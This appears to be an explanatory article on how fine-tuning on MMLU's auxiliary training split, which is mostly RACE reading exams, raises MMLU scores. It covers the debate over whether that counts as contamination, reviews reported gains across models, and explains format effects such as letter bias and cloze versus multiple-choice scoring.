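# Fine-Tuning on the Auxiliary Training Data of Benchmarks Such as MMLU, and What It Does to Their Scores

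## What is MMLU's auxiliary training split, and when does using it count as contamination?

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a test of broad academic and professional knowledge, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. It became one of the most common tests for comparing models. By mid-2024 the leading models answered about 88% of its questions correctly, and developers have since largely moved to harder tests.

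MMLU's auxiliary training split contains 99,842 practice questions from other exams and datasets. A model trained on them usually scores higher on MMLU, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, even if its training included none of MMLU's test questions. How to interpret such a gain depends first on what the practice questions are and how closely they resemble the test questions.

### Benchmarks, splits and training

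A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Researchers usually divide a dataset into parts called splits. The model learns from the training split, its developers try out settings on the validation split, and the test split gives the score they publish. Contamination usually means that the training data contains test questions, or versions of them, so that the score overstates performance on new questions. The model can then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out.

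During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand questions with their answers. Unlike these two stages of training, few-shot prompting does not change the model. The user puts a handful of solved examples before a new question, and the model continues the pattern. Prompting with no examples is called zero-shot.

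This distinction was new in 2020. Until then, researchers had mostly fine-tuned a model for each task. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released that year, could perform respectably on many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU with such models in mind.

### The exam and its scoring

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination, a US test for admission to postgraduate study. The paper reports 15,908 questions. Five in each subject form the development split, which supplies the solved examples for few-shot prompts. Another 1,540 form the validation split, and 14,079 form the test split. The three splits add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total. The downloadable test file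 has 14,042 questions, 37 fewer than the paper reports for that split.

MMLU uses multiple-choice scoring. The prompt opens with a line that names the subject, followed by up to five development questions with their answers, then the test question with its four options, labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". A program reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the four letters as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the answer, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. Some other benchmarks use cloze scoring, in which the prompt contains only the question, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer.

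Random guessing on four-option questions yields 25%. In the original paper, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to that, and the largest scored 43.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, relying partly on educated guesses because they did not have human results for every exam.

### Why the authors wrote no training split

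Most earlier benchmarks came with a large set of training questions from the same source as the test. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left this out because they wanted to measure what a model had learned from reading during pretraining. They argued that people, too, learn a subject by reading books and listening to others discuss it, not from question banks. Their example was law, which has a legal encyclopedia of 164 volumes but fewer than 5,000 available questions from the US multistate bar exam, too few for anyone to learn the whole of the law from them.

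Leaving out a matching training split had two practical advantages. A model that trains on thousands of questions from the same writers can learn their habits, such as making the right option longer than the wrong ones, instead of the subject. Without such a split, it has much less chance to do so. The benchmark could also cover far more subjects, since a hundred or so test questions are easier to find than thousands of training questions.

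"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" tested the older method once, by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, on about 2,000 additional law questions. The model scored 32.8% on MMLU's Professional Law subject. Continued pretraining on about 1.6 million legal case summaries before fine-tuning raised the score to 36.1%. The paper called this limited success. RoBERTa-base is tiny by later standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much practice questions can help a larger model.

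### What the auxiliary split contains

MMLU's 99,842 practice questions are an auxiliary split, meaning training questions that accompany a benchmark but come from different sources than its test questions. According to the dataset's short README file, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the data "could be used for fine-tuning", which matters for models that cannot learn from a few examples in a prompt. The README lists four sources: MCTest (children's stories with questions), ARC (school science questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and RACE (English reading-comprehension exams).

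By file size, nearly all of the data comes from RACE. In *mmmlu*, a copy of the data reposted on Hugging Face, RACE takes up 154 MB out of about 159 MB, or 97%. The next largest file, MCTest, is 1.8 MB, and the two ARC files together are about 0.75 MB.

RACE makes up a somewhat smaller share of the questions than of the bytes. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) reports 87,866 training questions, which would be 88% of the auxiliary questions if the file holds all of them. *UnifiedQA* (2020), a paper on a model trained on several of the same datasets, lists about 4,000 training questions for OpenBookQA and 1,400 for MCTest. RACE's share is larger in bytes because each question needs its passage, which averages about 320 words. The file has about 1,750 bytes per question, roughly the size of one passage and one question, so it seems to repeat the passage for every question about it.

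Fine-tuning on the auxiliary split is therefore mostly fine-tuning on English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Lai and colleagues collected these exams from three Chinese websites and kept only the questions with exactly four options, so RACE fits MMLU's format, but it calls for a different skill. The table compares a RACE question with one from MMLU's Professional Medicine subject, both shortened.

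| | RACE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the question | A story set in an English village about 150 years ago. The receiver of a letter has to pay the postage. Alice, who says she has no money, hands a letter back. A gentleman pays for her, and she explains that signs on the envelope had already given her the news. | A surgeon removes a man's thyroid and ties off several vessels on the left side of the neck. Afterwards the calcium in the man's blood is low. |
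| Question | Why did the girl return the letter? | Damage to which vessel explains the finding? |
| Options | A. She did not know whose it was. B. She could not pay. C. She wanted it but would not open it. D. She knew its message already. | A. A costocervical trunk branch. B. An external carotid branch. C. A thyrocervical trunk branch. D. An internal jugular tributary. |
| Answer | D | C |

A reader who finishes the story can answer the RACE question, but one who stops halfway will pick B. The MMLU question requires knowing which artery supplies the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, however carefully one reads. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) draws the same contrast between the training data supplied with MMLU, which focus on reading comprehension, and the test, which is about general knowledge.

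One small file, aux_law_90s.csv, does not fit this description. Its name suggests law questions from the 1990s, and at 1.35 MB it is larger than the OpenBookQA file. It may well hold the law questions that Hendrycks and colleagues gathered for their RoBERTa experiment. If it does, its questions are much closer to MMLU's than RACE's are, since Professional Law is one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

The way the data is packaged could also easily lead someone to mistake the auxiliary questions for MMLU's own training split. TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a catalogue page for one version of MMLU, lists 100 test questions, 11 validation questions, 5 development questions and 99,842 auxiliary questions under abstract algebra. It lists the same 99,842 under anatomy, astronomy and other subjects. According to the description of a lighter copy on AlphaNeural, the original version loads the auxiliary questions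 by default with every subject and duplicates them. The copy, which leaves them out, takes 7 MB, against 162 MB for the original. Someone who loads the algebra questions from the original gets almost a thousand auxiliary questions for each test question, and hardly any of them are about algebra.

### Four degrees of closeness

Training data can resemble a test question more or less closely. One of MMLU's questions asks how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain. (Somatic cells are the body's ordinary cells, as opposed to eggs and sperm, and the answer is 46.) Four kinds of training question could bear on it:

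1. The same question, word for word, apart from formatting.
2. A semantic duplicate, which differs in wording but teaches what a model needs to answer the test question. "A human skin cell has how many chromosomes?" would be one.
3. Another question from the same source, say a question about photosynthesis from the same practice exam.
4. A different question in the same format, such as the one about Alice's letter, which shares with the chromosome question only its four lettered options.

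Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues define the first two precisely in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). An exact duplicate contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting. A training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, regardless of wording. They found a semantic duplicate of a problem from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data included code that does the same job with a different method and different variable names. A training item that poses a more general problem also counts, as long as its solution carries over to the test item.

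Many benchmarks are designed with training questions from the same source as their test questions. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the standard example. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write 8,500 problems, divided them into 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and fine-tuned models on the training split. If many problems follow one template, a model can pass the test by learning the template, so they asked for varied problems to make the score on unseen ones more meaningful. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's training split therefore prepares a model for the same kind of problems that the test contains. MMLU's auxiliary split does not match its test in this way. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes it as "not an i.i.d. split of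 MMLU", meaning that its questions are not a random draw from the same pool as the test questions.

The same training data can be closer to one benchmark's test than to another's. A model fine-tuned on MMLU's auxiliary split has practised on questions from the same sources as the test splits of RACE (4,934 questions), ARC and OpenBookQA, but for MMLU it has practised mainly the format. Anyone who uses ARC to check whether a gain on MMLU carries over to other tests has to allow for this same-source practice.

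Researchers who want training questions from the same source as MMLU's have to take them from the benchmark itself. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) openly fine-tuned models on the test split, because MMLU has "no formal training set", and measured accuracy on the validation split. Training on a test split usually contaminates the score, but here the score came from validation questions that were kept out of training.

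### What people call contamination

Training on MMLU's test questions clearly contaminates its score. This can happen unintentionally, because the questions came from the open web, which is also a source of pretraining data.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term soft contamination for semantic duplicates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses a broader standard that includes paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic data. Its test is whether the model has already been exposed to information "sufficient to point toward the correct answer". That standard is too broad for an exam like MMLU, because it would count a biology textbook that gives the number of human chromosomes. Hendrycks and colleagues intended MMLU to reward learning from textbooks during pretraining.

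Researchers disagree more about training on questions from the same source as the test. Cobbe and colleagues treat it as normal preparation. Spiesberger and colleagues give a reason for concern. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half left out of training. They use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, which allows that the model learned something.

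Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether training on MMLU's auxiliary split counts as contamination. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use the term "benchmark leakage" for any case where test data or related data, including a benchmark's training set, enter a model's pretraining. Fine-tuning on the auxiliary split is the mildest of the four leakage settings they test, and they want developers to avoid it. They argue that MMLU is meant as a zero-shot or few-shot test, and that training on such data turns it into a test of a familiar task. They also worry that developers often do not disclose their pretraining data.

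Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the same practice as legitimate. They class it as training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark sets. They say this, unlike training on the test questions themselves, "is not a malpractice". They use the auxiliary split as a remedy, fine-tuning every model on it before comparing them. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) similarly distinguishes task relatedness, which it describes as expected in any general fine-tuning mixture, from leakage of test items. It also reports that the developers of Flan, a large collection of fine-tuning tasks, took a stricter approach, keeping MMLU out of their data and also removing 44 tasks related to it.

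The two groups of researchers agree more than their terms suggest. If one developer fine-tunes a model on the auxiliary split, another does not, and the first model scores higher on MMLU, Zhou and colleagues would call the comparison unfair and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would call it confounded. Neither group would conclude that the first model knows more. They disagree about the remedy. Zhou and colleagues would keep such data out of training, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would train every model on it. MMLU's creators clearly allowed fine-tuning on the split. Their README offers the data for that purpose, and their paper lists transfer from other datasets as an accepted way to take the test, alongside zero-shot and few-shot prompting.

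There is a good case for using the word "contamination" only when the training data contains a test question or a semantic duplicate of one. The model has then practised the answer to that question, and its score on it no longer predicts how it would do on a new one. Practice on questions from the same source or in the same format can also make scores misleading, but the problem then is that the models being compared had unequal preparation, which deleting individual training questions would not fix. By this definition, fine-tuning on MMLU's auxiliary split is contamination only to the extent that its questions duplicate test questions. Duplicates are unlikely among stories like the one about Alice and her postage, and more likely in the law file and the science questions.

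## How much does training on the auxiliary split raise an MMLU score?

For models released between 2021 and late 2023, training on MMLU's auxiliary split typically raised the MMLU score by 9 or 10 percentage points, though gains ranged from 3 points to almost 17. Models from 2024 gained far less.

### Early evidence

Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish a comparison of MMLU scores before and after training on the split. The closest result in their paper is a test of UnifiedQA, a version of Google's language model T5 that had been fine-tuned on several of the question-answering datasets in the split. The largest UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 48.9% of MMLU's questions correctly without having been trained on any of them. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, with 16 times as many parameters and with solved examples in the prompt. UnifiedQA scored higher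 in all four of MMLU's subject groups, by 3.5 points in science and mathematics and by 6.2 in the social sciences. A version with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7%, almost the same as GPT-3.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning and model size both help. They are probably right, but we can't tell from their comparison how much fine-tuning helps, because they gave no score for T5 without it. GPT-3 and UnifiedQA also differed in their pretraining text and in how their answers were determined. GPT-3's answer came from comparing the probabilities of the four letters, while UnifiedQA's was the option that shared the most words with the text it wrote.

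The starting model mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned three other models on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and MMLU's own development and validation questions. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 32.4%, 11 points below the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA. RoBERTa-base and ALBERT, which are smaller still, reached 27.9% and 27.1%, barely better than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed the difference to T5's larger pretraining dataset.

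Training on questions much closer to the test raised a small model's score only a little more. RoBERTa-base scored 32.8% on Professional Law after training on the 2,000 law questions described earlier, but there is no law score for the same model without them. It averaged 27.9% across the humanities, which include law, after training on UnifiedQA's questions, so the law questions may have added about five points.

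### The 2023 experiment

Zhou and colleagues made the missing before-and-after comparison. They chose four pretrained models whose developers had described the pretraining data or checked it for contamination:

- GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, an open model built like GPT-3.
- phi-1.5, also with 1.3 billion, which its developers trained on a small amount of textbook-like text.
- OpenLLaMA, with 3 billion, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA.
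- LLaMA-2, with 7 billion, from Meta itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested each model on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt. They then trained four copies of it on different data and tested those. The first copy was trained on the auxiliary split alone, and the second on the split and the training sets of all the other benchmarks in the study. The third got all of this data and the test prompts, meaning the task instructions and solved examples that come before a test question. The fourth got the test questions as well. They included this last copy only for reference and warned developers never to train on test questions. The table gives the MMLU scores in percent.

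| Model | No extra training | Auxiliary split | All training sets | Training sets and test prompts | Training sets, test prompts and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 24.04 | 35.84 | 35.10 | 36.15 | 52.25 |
| phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 42.87 | 46.08 | 45.20 | 46.80 | 75.05 |
| OpenLLaMA (3B) | 26.49 | 43.12 | 44.86 | 48.31 | 87.31 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 42.95 | 51.61 | 52.15 | 56.04 | 96.34 |

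Training on the auxiliary split alone added 11.8 points for GPT-Neo, 3.2 for phi-1.5, 16.6 for OpenLLaMA and 8.7 for LLaMA-2, an average of 10. LLaMA-2's gain is about 1,200 more correct answers on a test of 14,042 questions.

Chance in the choice of test questions can't explain gains this large. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.42 percentage points for p = 0.43 and n = 14,042. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.6 points, or less when both models answer the same questions. Even phi-1.5's gain is more than five times as large. But the formula doesn't cover variation between training runs, and Zhou and colleagues gave only one score for each model and condition. Repeating the training with the questions in a different order might change the gains somewhat.

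A model's starting score did not predict its gain well. Phi-1.5 and LLaMA-2 started within a tenth of a point of each other, but LLaMA-2 gained almost three times as much. GPT-Neo and OpenLLaMA both started near the level of guessing, so their starting scores were almost useless as a measure of their knowledge.

Gains this large can make a smaller model look better than a larger one. After training on the split, OpenLLaMA scored slightly higher than a LLaMA-2 model that had more than twice as many parameters but hadn't been trained on the split. LLaMA-2 trained on the split overtook the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a larger model that Zhou and colleagues list at 46.90%.

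Adding the other benchmarks' training sets made little further difference to MMLU scores. Two models lost almost a point and two gained, and only OpenLLaMA's gain of 1.7 points is distinguishable from sampling error. Adding the test prompts raised scores by another 1 to 4 points. The solved examples in an MMLU prompt normally come from the 285-question development split. If Zhou and colleagues followed that practice, this condition included some real MMLU questions, though none from the test split.

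Training on the test questions raised scores much more, by 28 to 61 points. The auxiliary split alone produced 10% to 42% of that rise, depending on the model. The gain from training on the test questions also depended on how well the model could memorise. LLaMA-2 came close to a perfect score, while GPT-Neo still got almost half of the questions wrong. A mediocre score therefore doesn't prove that a small model's training data was free of test questions.

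### What happened on other tests

Zhou and colleagues tested the same models on 15 other benchmarks. Training on the auxiliary split alone had very uneven effects on the scores. The table shows six of these benchmarks, with the score in percent before and after that training.

| Test | Task | GPT-Neo | phi-1.5 | OpenLLaMA | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Choose an answer about a Chinese dialogue | 24.18 → 40.48 | 24.97 → 42.91 | 24.81 → 49.37 | 37.72 → 78.10 |
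| ARC-Challenge | Answer a harder school science question | 23.29 → 27.39 | 44.97 → 48.63 | 33.87 → 35.41 | 41.30 → 36.52 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer an easier school science question | 55.98 → 50.93 | 75.84 → 75.93 | 69.57 → 58.92 | 72.52 → 61.87 |
| RACE-High | Answer a question on an English passage | 34.83 → 32.63 | 38.76 → 47.85 | 40.10 → 37.61 | 38.47 → 34.07 |
| GSM8K | Write out the solution to a mathematics problem | 2.05 → 0.08 | 28.51 → 10.24 | 3.34 → 0.00 | 12.96 → 2.43 |
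| CoQA | Write a short answer about an English passage | 30.35 → 0.20 | 31.57 → 10.85 | 54.97 → 0.63 | 25.88 → 0.00 |

Zhou and colleagues read the losses as a sign that too much emphasis on one task may make a model less able to generalise. A loss of ability does not easily explain some of the numbers. After the training, LLaMA-2 correctly answered 78% of the questions about Chinese dialogues but none of the CoQA questions about English passages. It had just been trained on tens of thousands of English passages, so it is very unlikely to have lost the ability to read them. More likely, it no longer wrote answers in the form that CoQA requires. CoQA and GSM8K both require written answers, while the auxiliary split is multiple choice, and a model trained only on multiple-choice questions could easily stop writing out its answers.

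The scores on RACE and ARC are more surprising, because the auxiliary split contains training questions from both. RACE supplies most of the split, yet three of the four models did worse on RACE-High. ARC-Easy scores also fell for three models, and LLaMA-2 lost almost 5 points on ARC-Challenge. The scoring method may be responsible. Zhou and colleagues say they tested RACE in much the same way as GPT-3's developers, who used cloze scoring, in which the prompt omits the list of options. ARC is usually scored that way too. Practice at picking from a list would then help little and might even hurt.

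LLaMA-2 was trained on ARC questions, yet its score rose 9 points on MMLU and fell 5 on ARC-Challenge. Whatever the reason for the fall, it means that a lower score on a test from the same source as the training questions doesn't rule out this training.

On C3, by contrast, the extra training revealed an ability that LLaMA-2 already had. Zhou and colleagues call such improvements spurious, since the four models had seen very little Chinese in pretraining. Their example is GPT-Neo's rise from 24.18% to 48.62%, but that score comes from the copy trained on all the training sets, including C3's. Training on the auxiliary split alone raised GPT-Neo's score to 40.48% and roughly doubled the scores of OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-2. The split's English exams can't have taught these models Chinese. LLaMA-2 must already have been able to follow the dialogues, or at least to match the options to them, and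 its first score understated that. After the extra training it even passed the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scored 71.40%, but the gain makes a comparison between those two models misleading.

### Lost ability or lost habit?

Zhou and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps separate the two. They took the copies of GPT-Neo, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-2 that they had trained on all the training sets and tested them on three tasks outside that data: XSum (summarising a news article), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HumanEval (writing short programs). They then applied instruction tuning (fine-tuning on varied requests with good responses) to these copies and to models without the benchmark training.

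Benchmark training cut LLaMA-2's summarisation score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 8.67 to 0.25. Instruction tuning raised it back to 8.55, close to the 8.64 scored by a copy that had the same tuning but no benchmark training. This is consistent with the model having lost the habit of summarising, because a model that had forgotten how to summarise would not have recovered so fully after general training in following instructions.

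Scores on the other two tasks recovered less well. On LAMBADA, LLaMA-2 scored 53.6% after benchmark training and instruction tuning, and 60.3% after instruction tuning alone. On HumanEval, it scored 20.7% and 28.7%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that gap is 13 problems and could partly be chance. But all three models scored lower on both tasks with the benchmark training than without it, which suggests that it did some lasting damage.

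A commercial model would not necessarily show the same damage. Zhou and colleagues trained their copies only on benchmark data, and they point out that the results might differ if a developer mixed the same data into pretraining or into a larger set of instructions. A developer who wants a usable chatbot would mix it. The varied data would probably preserve the model's habit of writing, and its MMLU score might then rise without an obvious drop on other tests. The experiment did not test this, nor did it vary the share of benchmark data.

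### Smaller gains since 2024

In a larger study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned 56 pretrained models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the auxiliary split. Their results for older models agree with the 2023 figures. Among the models trained before November 2023, excluding the smallest, one pass through the split raised MMLU scores by an average of 8.6 points. This gain is very large for the amount of training, since the split contains about 30 million tokens and LLaMA-2 was pretrained on 2 trillion, more than 60,000 times as many.

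The effect also depended on the number of questions used for fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the older models in this study began to beat guessing only at about the size of Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open research models. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions from the split, they did so at about the size of Pythia 410M, which has one-seventeenth as many parameters.

In the same study, models trained after November 2023 gained about 7 points less from the split than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation. The older models gained 8.6 points on average, so the newer ones gained perhaps a point or two, probably because their developers had already included similar practice material in pretraining.

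Fine-tuning on the split can lower a score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first used a common learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At that rate, benchmark accuracy fell for several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2, and the researchers had to cut the rate to a tenth. To check whether their settings had favoured the older models, they picked the best of five learning rates for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The difference between the two groups changed by only one point, so poor settings don't explain why the newer models gained so little.

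The newest models in that study date from mid-2024, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models, all released before 2025, on the training sets of 24 benchmarks, which did not include MMLU. They note that some models may already have been trained on these public datasets during pretraining, which would limit the benefit of fine-tuning on them. The same caution applies to MMLU's auxiliary split, because two of its sources, ARC and OpenBookQA, are among the 24 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also note that some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning, which makes it hard for outsiders to measure the effect on the leading models.

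Other recent papers do report large MMLU gains from fine-tuning, but they did not use the auxiliary split, and their starting scores need checking. In *Fragments to Facts* (2025), a study of attacks that recover facts from a model's training data, Llama 3 8B rose from 41.3% to 48.7% after one pass through the fine-tuning data and to 56.5% after ten. The researchers used MMLU to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the model, and they attribute most of the rise to the model following the answer format more strictly. Llama 3 8B usually scores above 65% when the prompt contains five solved examples, so their test must have severely lowered the untuned model's score, and fine-tuning made up only part of the difference.

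Solved examples in the prompt can provide some of the same gain as fine-tuning. In the original MMLU paper, they raised GPT-3's score from about 37.7% to 43.9% without any training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU itself. The model's humanities score rose by about 6 points when the prompt contained no examples. With seven examples in the prompt, one version of the training that had produced such a rise lowered the score by 2.4 points. The test had 1,000 questions across four subject groups, so if the groups were of equal size, each score has a standard error of about 3 points and the small loss may be noise. Still, there was no sign of the 6-point gain when the prompt contained examples. Zhou and colleagues used five examples in every MMLU prompt, so the gains they found in older models were in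 addition to any gain from the examples.

The best current models have little room to improve on MMLU. A model that already answers 88% of the questions correctly can gain at most 12 points, which is less than OpenLLaMA gained from training on the auxiliary split alone.

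## Why does the score rise when no test question has been seen?

The auxiliary split can teach a model how to answer lettered questions, but it consists mostly of reading exercises, so it can teach very little of the medicine, law or physics that MMLU tests. Many older models scored close to 25% partly because they could not turn what they knew into the right letter. Practice in the format raised their scores without adding much to their knowledge. The main evidence for this explanation, the 56-model study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, is strong for MMLU and weaker for some of the other benchmarks they tested.

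### What a lettered question requires

A language model can know the answer to a multiple-choice question and still get it wrong. It also has to learn to read the four options, match the one it favours to the right letter, and avoid a bias towards any particular letter.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the link between answer options and their letters "symbol binding". They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it answered A, for pizza. When they reversed the list, GPT-3 still answered A, which now meant French beans.

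To measure the problem, they put the four options of 100 OpenBookQA science questions in all 24 possible orders and counted how often a model chose its most common answer to each question. A model that always answers A picks the same option in only 25% of the orders, and GPT-2 scored close to that. GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as two models that OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further: Codex, trained on computer code, and InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions. The table shows the three models' percentage accuracy on OpenBookQA. The cloze figure is the best of three variants.

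| Model | Cloze scoring | Multiple-choice scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 83.0 |

InstructGPT's extra training hardly changed its cloze score but added 36 points to its multiple-choice score. If the training had mainly taught it science, both scores should have risen. On a set of reading questions from RACE, InstructGPT did beat GPT-3 under both methods, by about 10 points under cloze scoring and by 39 under multiple choice, so some of the gain there probably reflects better reading.

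A preference for particular letters can also distort a score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found such preferences across 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers fell equally often on each letter, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. It scored 53.1% on the whole test, 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D. GPT-3.5 favoured C instead. In most cases the preference shrank when the researchers removed the letters, but hardly changed when they shuffled the letters among the positions. The letters therefore seem to matter more than the order of the options.

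Models can pick up the multiple-choice format suddenly during pretraining. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed a task that requires no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested could write the right colour when there were no letters. But an early version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, an open research model, picked the right letter about as often as chance. Between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, its accuracy rose to almost 100%, though it still did poorly on harder multiple-choice tests.

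Models' internal activity also suggests that choosing an option and naming its letter are separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the answers of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, from this activity. Just after a model had processed the last option, the classifiers could predict the position of its choice in the list. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the classifiers could not predict which letter the model would give until close to the point where it had to answer. A model could therefore choose the right option and still give the wrong letter.

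### One question, scored both ways

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, uses this school science question as an example: "Which material makes up most of Earth's core?" The options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz, and the right answer is B.

Under multiple-choice scoring, the most probable of the four letters counts as the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of each letter as the product of two things, rescaled so that the four add up to 100%:

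probability of a letter ∝ pull of the letter × support for the option beside it

The pull is the model's bias toward a letter regardless of the option it labels, and the support is how strongly the model favours an option based on its content. The invented numbers below show how a model can favour iron on content and still answer A.

| Option | Support for the option | Pull of the letter | Product | Probability of the letter |
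|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | 44% |
| B. iron | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 36% |
| C. magma | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.038 | 15% |
| D. quartz | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% |

If fine-tuning only removed the model's preference for some answer letters over others, the model would answer B without having learned any geology. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions about almost any subject should have roughly this effect if the right answers fall on all four letters, because a model that keeps choosing A would keep getting questions wrong.

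Cloze scoring compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, so there are no letters to link or favour. Long answers tend to be less probable simply because they contain more text, and a common correction is to divide by length:

score of an answer = ln(probability of the answer given the question) ÷ number of characters in the answer

Suppose the model gives "iron" a probability of 6% and "magma" 1.2%. Each word's score is the natural log of its probability divided by its number of characters, including the space before it. "Iron" scores ln(0.06) ÷ 5 = −0.56 and "magma" scores ln(0.012) ÷ 6 = −0.74, so "iron" wins. If the model had given "iron" 2%, its score would have been −0.78 and "magma" would have won, even though it was the less probable word. Gu and colleagues describe several other corrections, and the best one varies by benchmark.

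A more basic weakness of cloze scoring is that the model cannot compare the options. The question about Earth's core includes the words "which of the following materials", but under cloze scoring no list follows. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models without solved examples in the prompt. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% under multiple-choice scoring and 40.1% under cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they did better under cloze scoring, averaging 70.8% against 34.4% under multiple choice. Since the scoring method can change the results this much, neither method gives a pure measure of what a model knows.

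The better method also depends on how far a model's training has progressed. Gu and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model (an earlier release of the Olmo model above) through pretraining. Early on, it scored above chance on MMLU under cloze scoring but no better than chance under multiple choice. At around 400 billion tokens its multiple-choice score began to rise, and it soon overtook the cloze score. Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model both ways and keeping the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later model in the series, used only multiple choice for MMLU, because all the models it compared did much better that way.

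### Older and newer models at equal compute

Models differ in how much practice with lettered questions their pretraining included. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked whether this explains why newer models score higher than older ones. They used base models, which are pretrained models not yet fine-tuned into chatbots. They included only models with a known number of training tokens so they could estimate pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 8 × 10²² operations for LLaMA-2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens.

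"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" divides the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after. From about then, developers began to report practices that bring pretraining closer to the tests. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text as questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different data mixtures and used benchmark scores to choose among them.

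The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy, as a share of questions.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- c is the value of log C at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with log C above that point.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
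- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.

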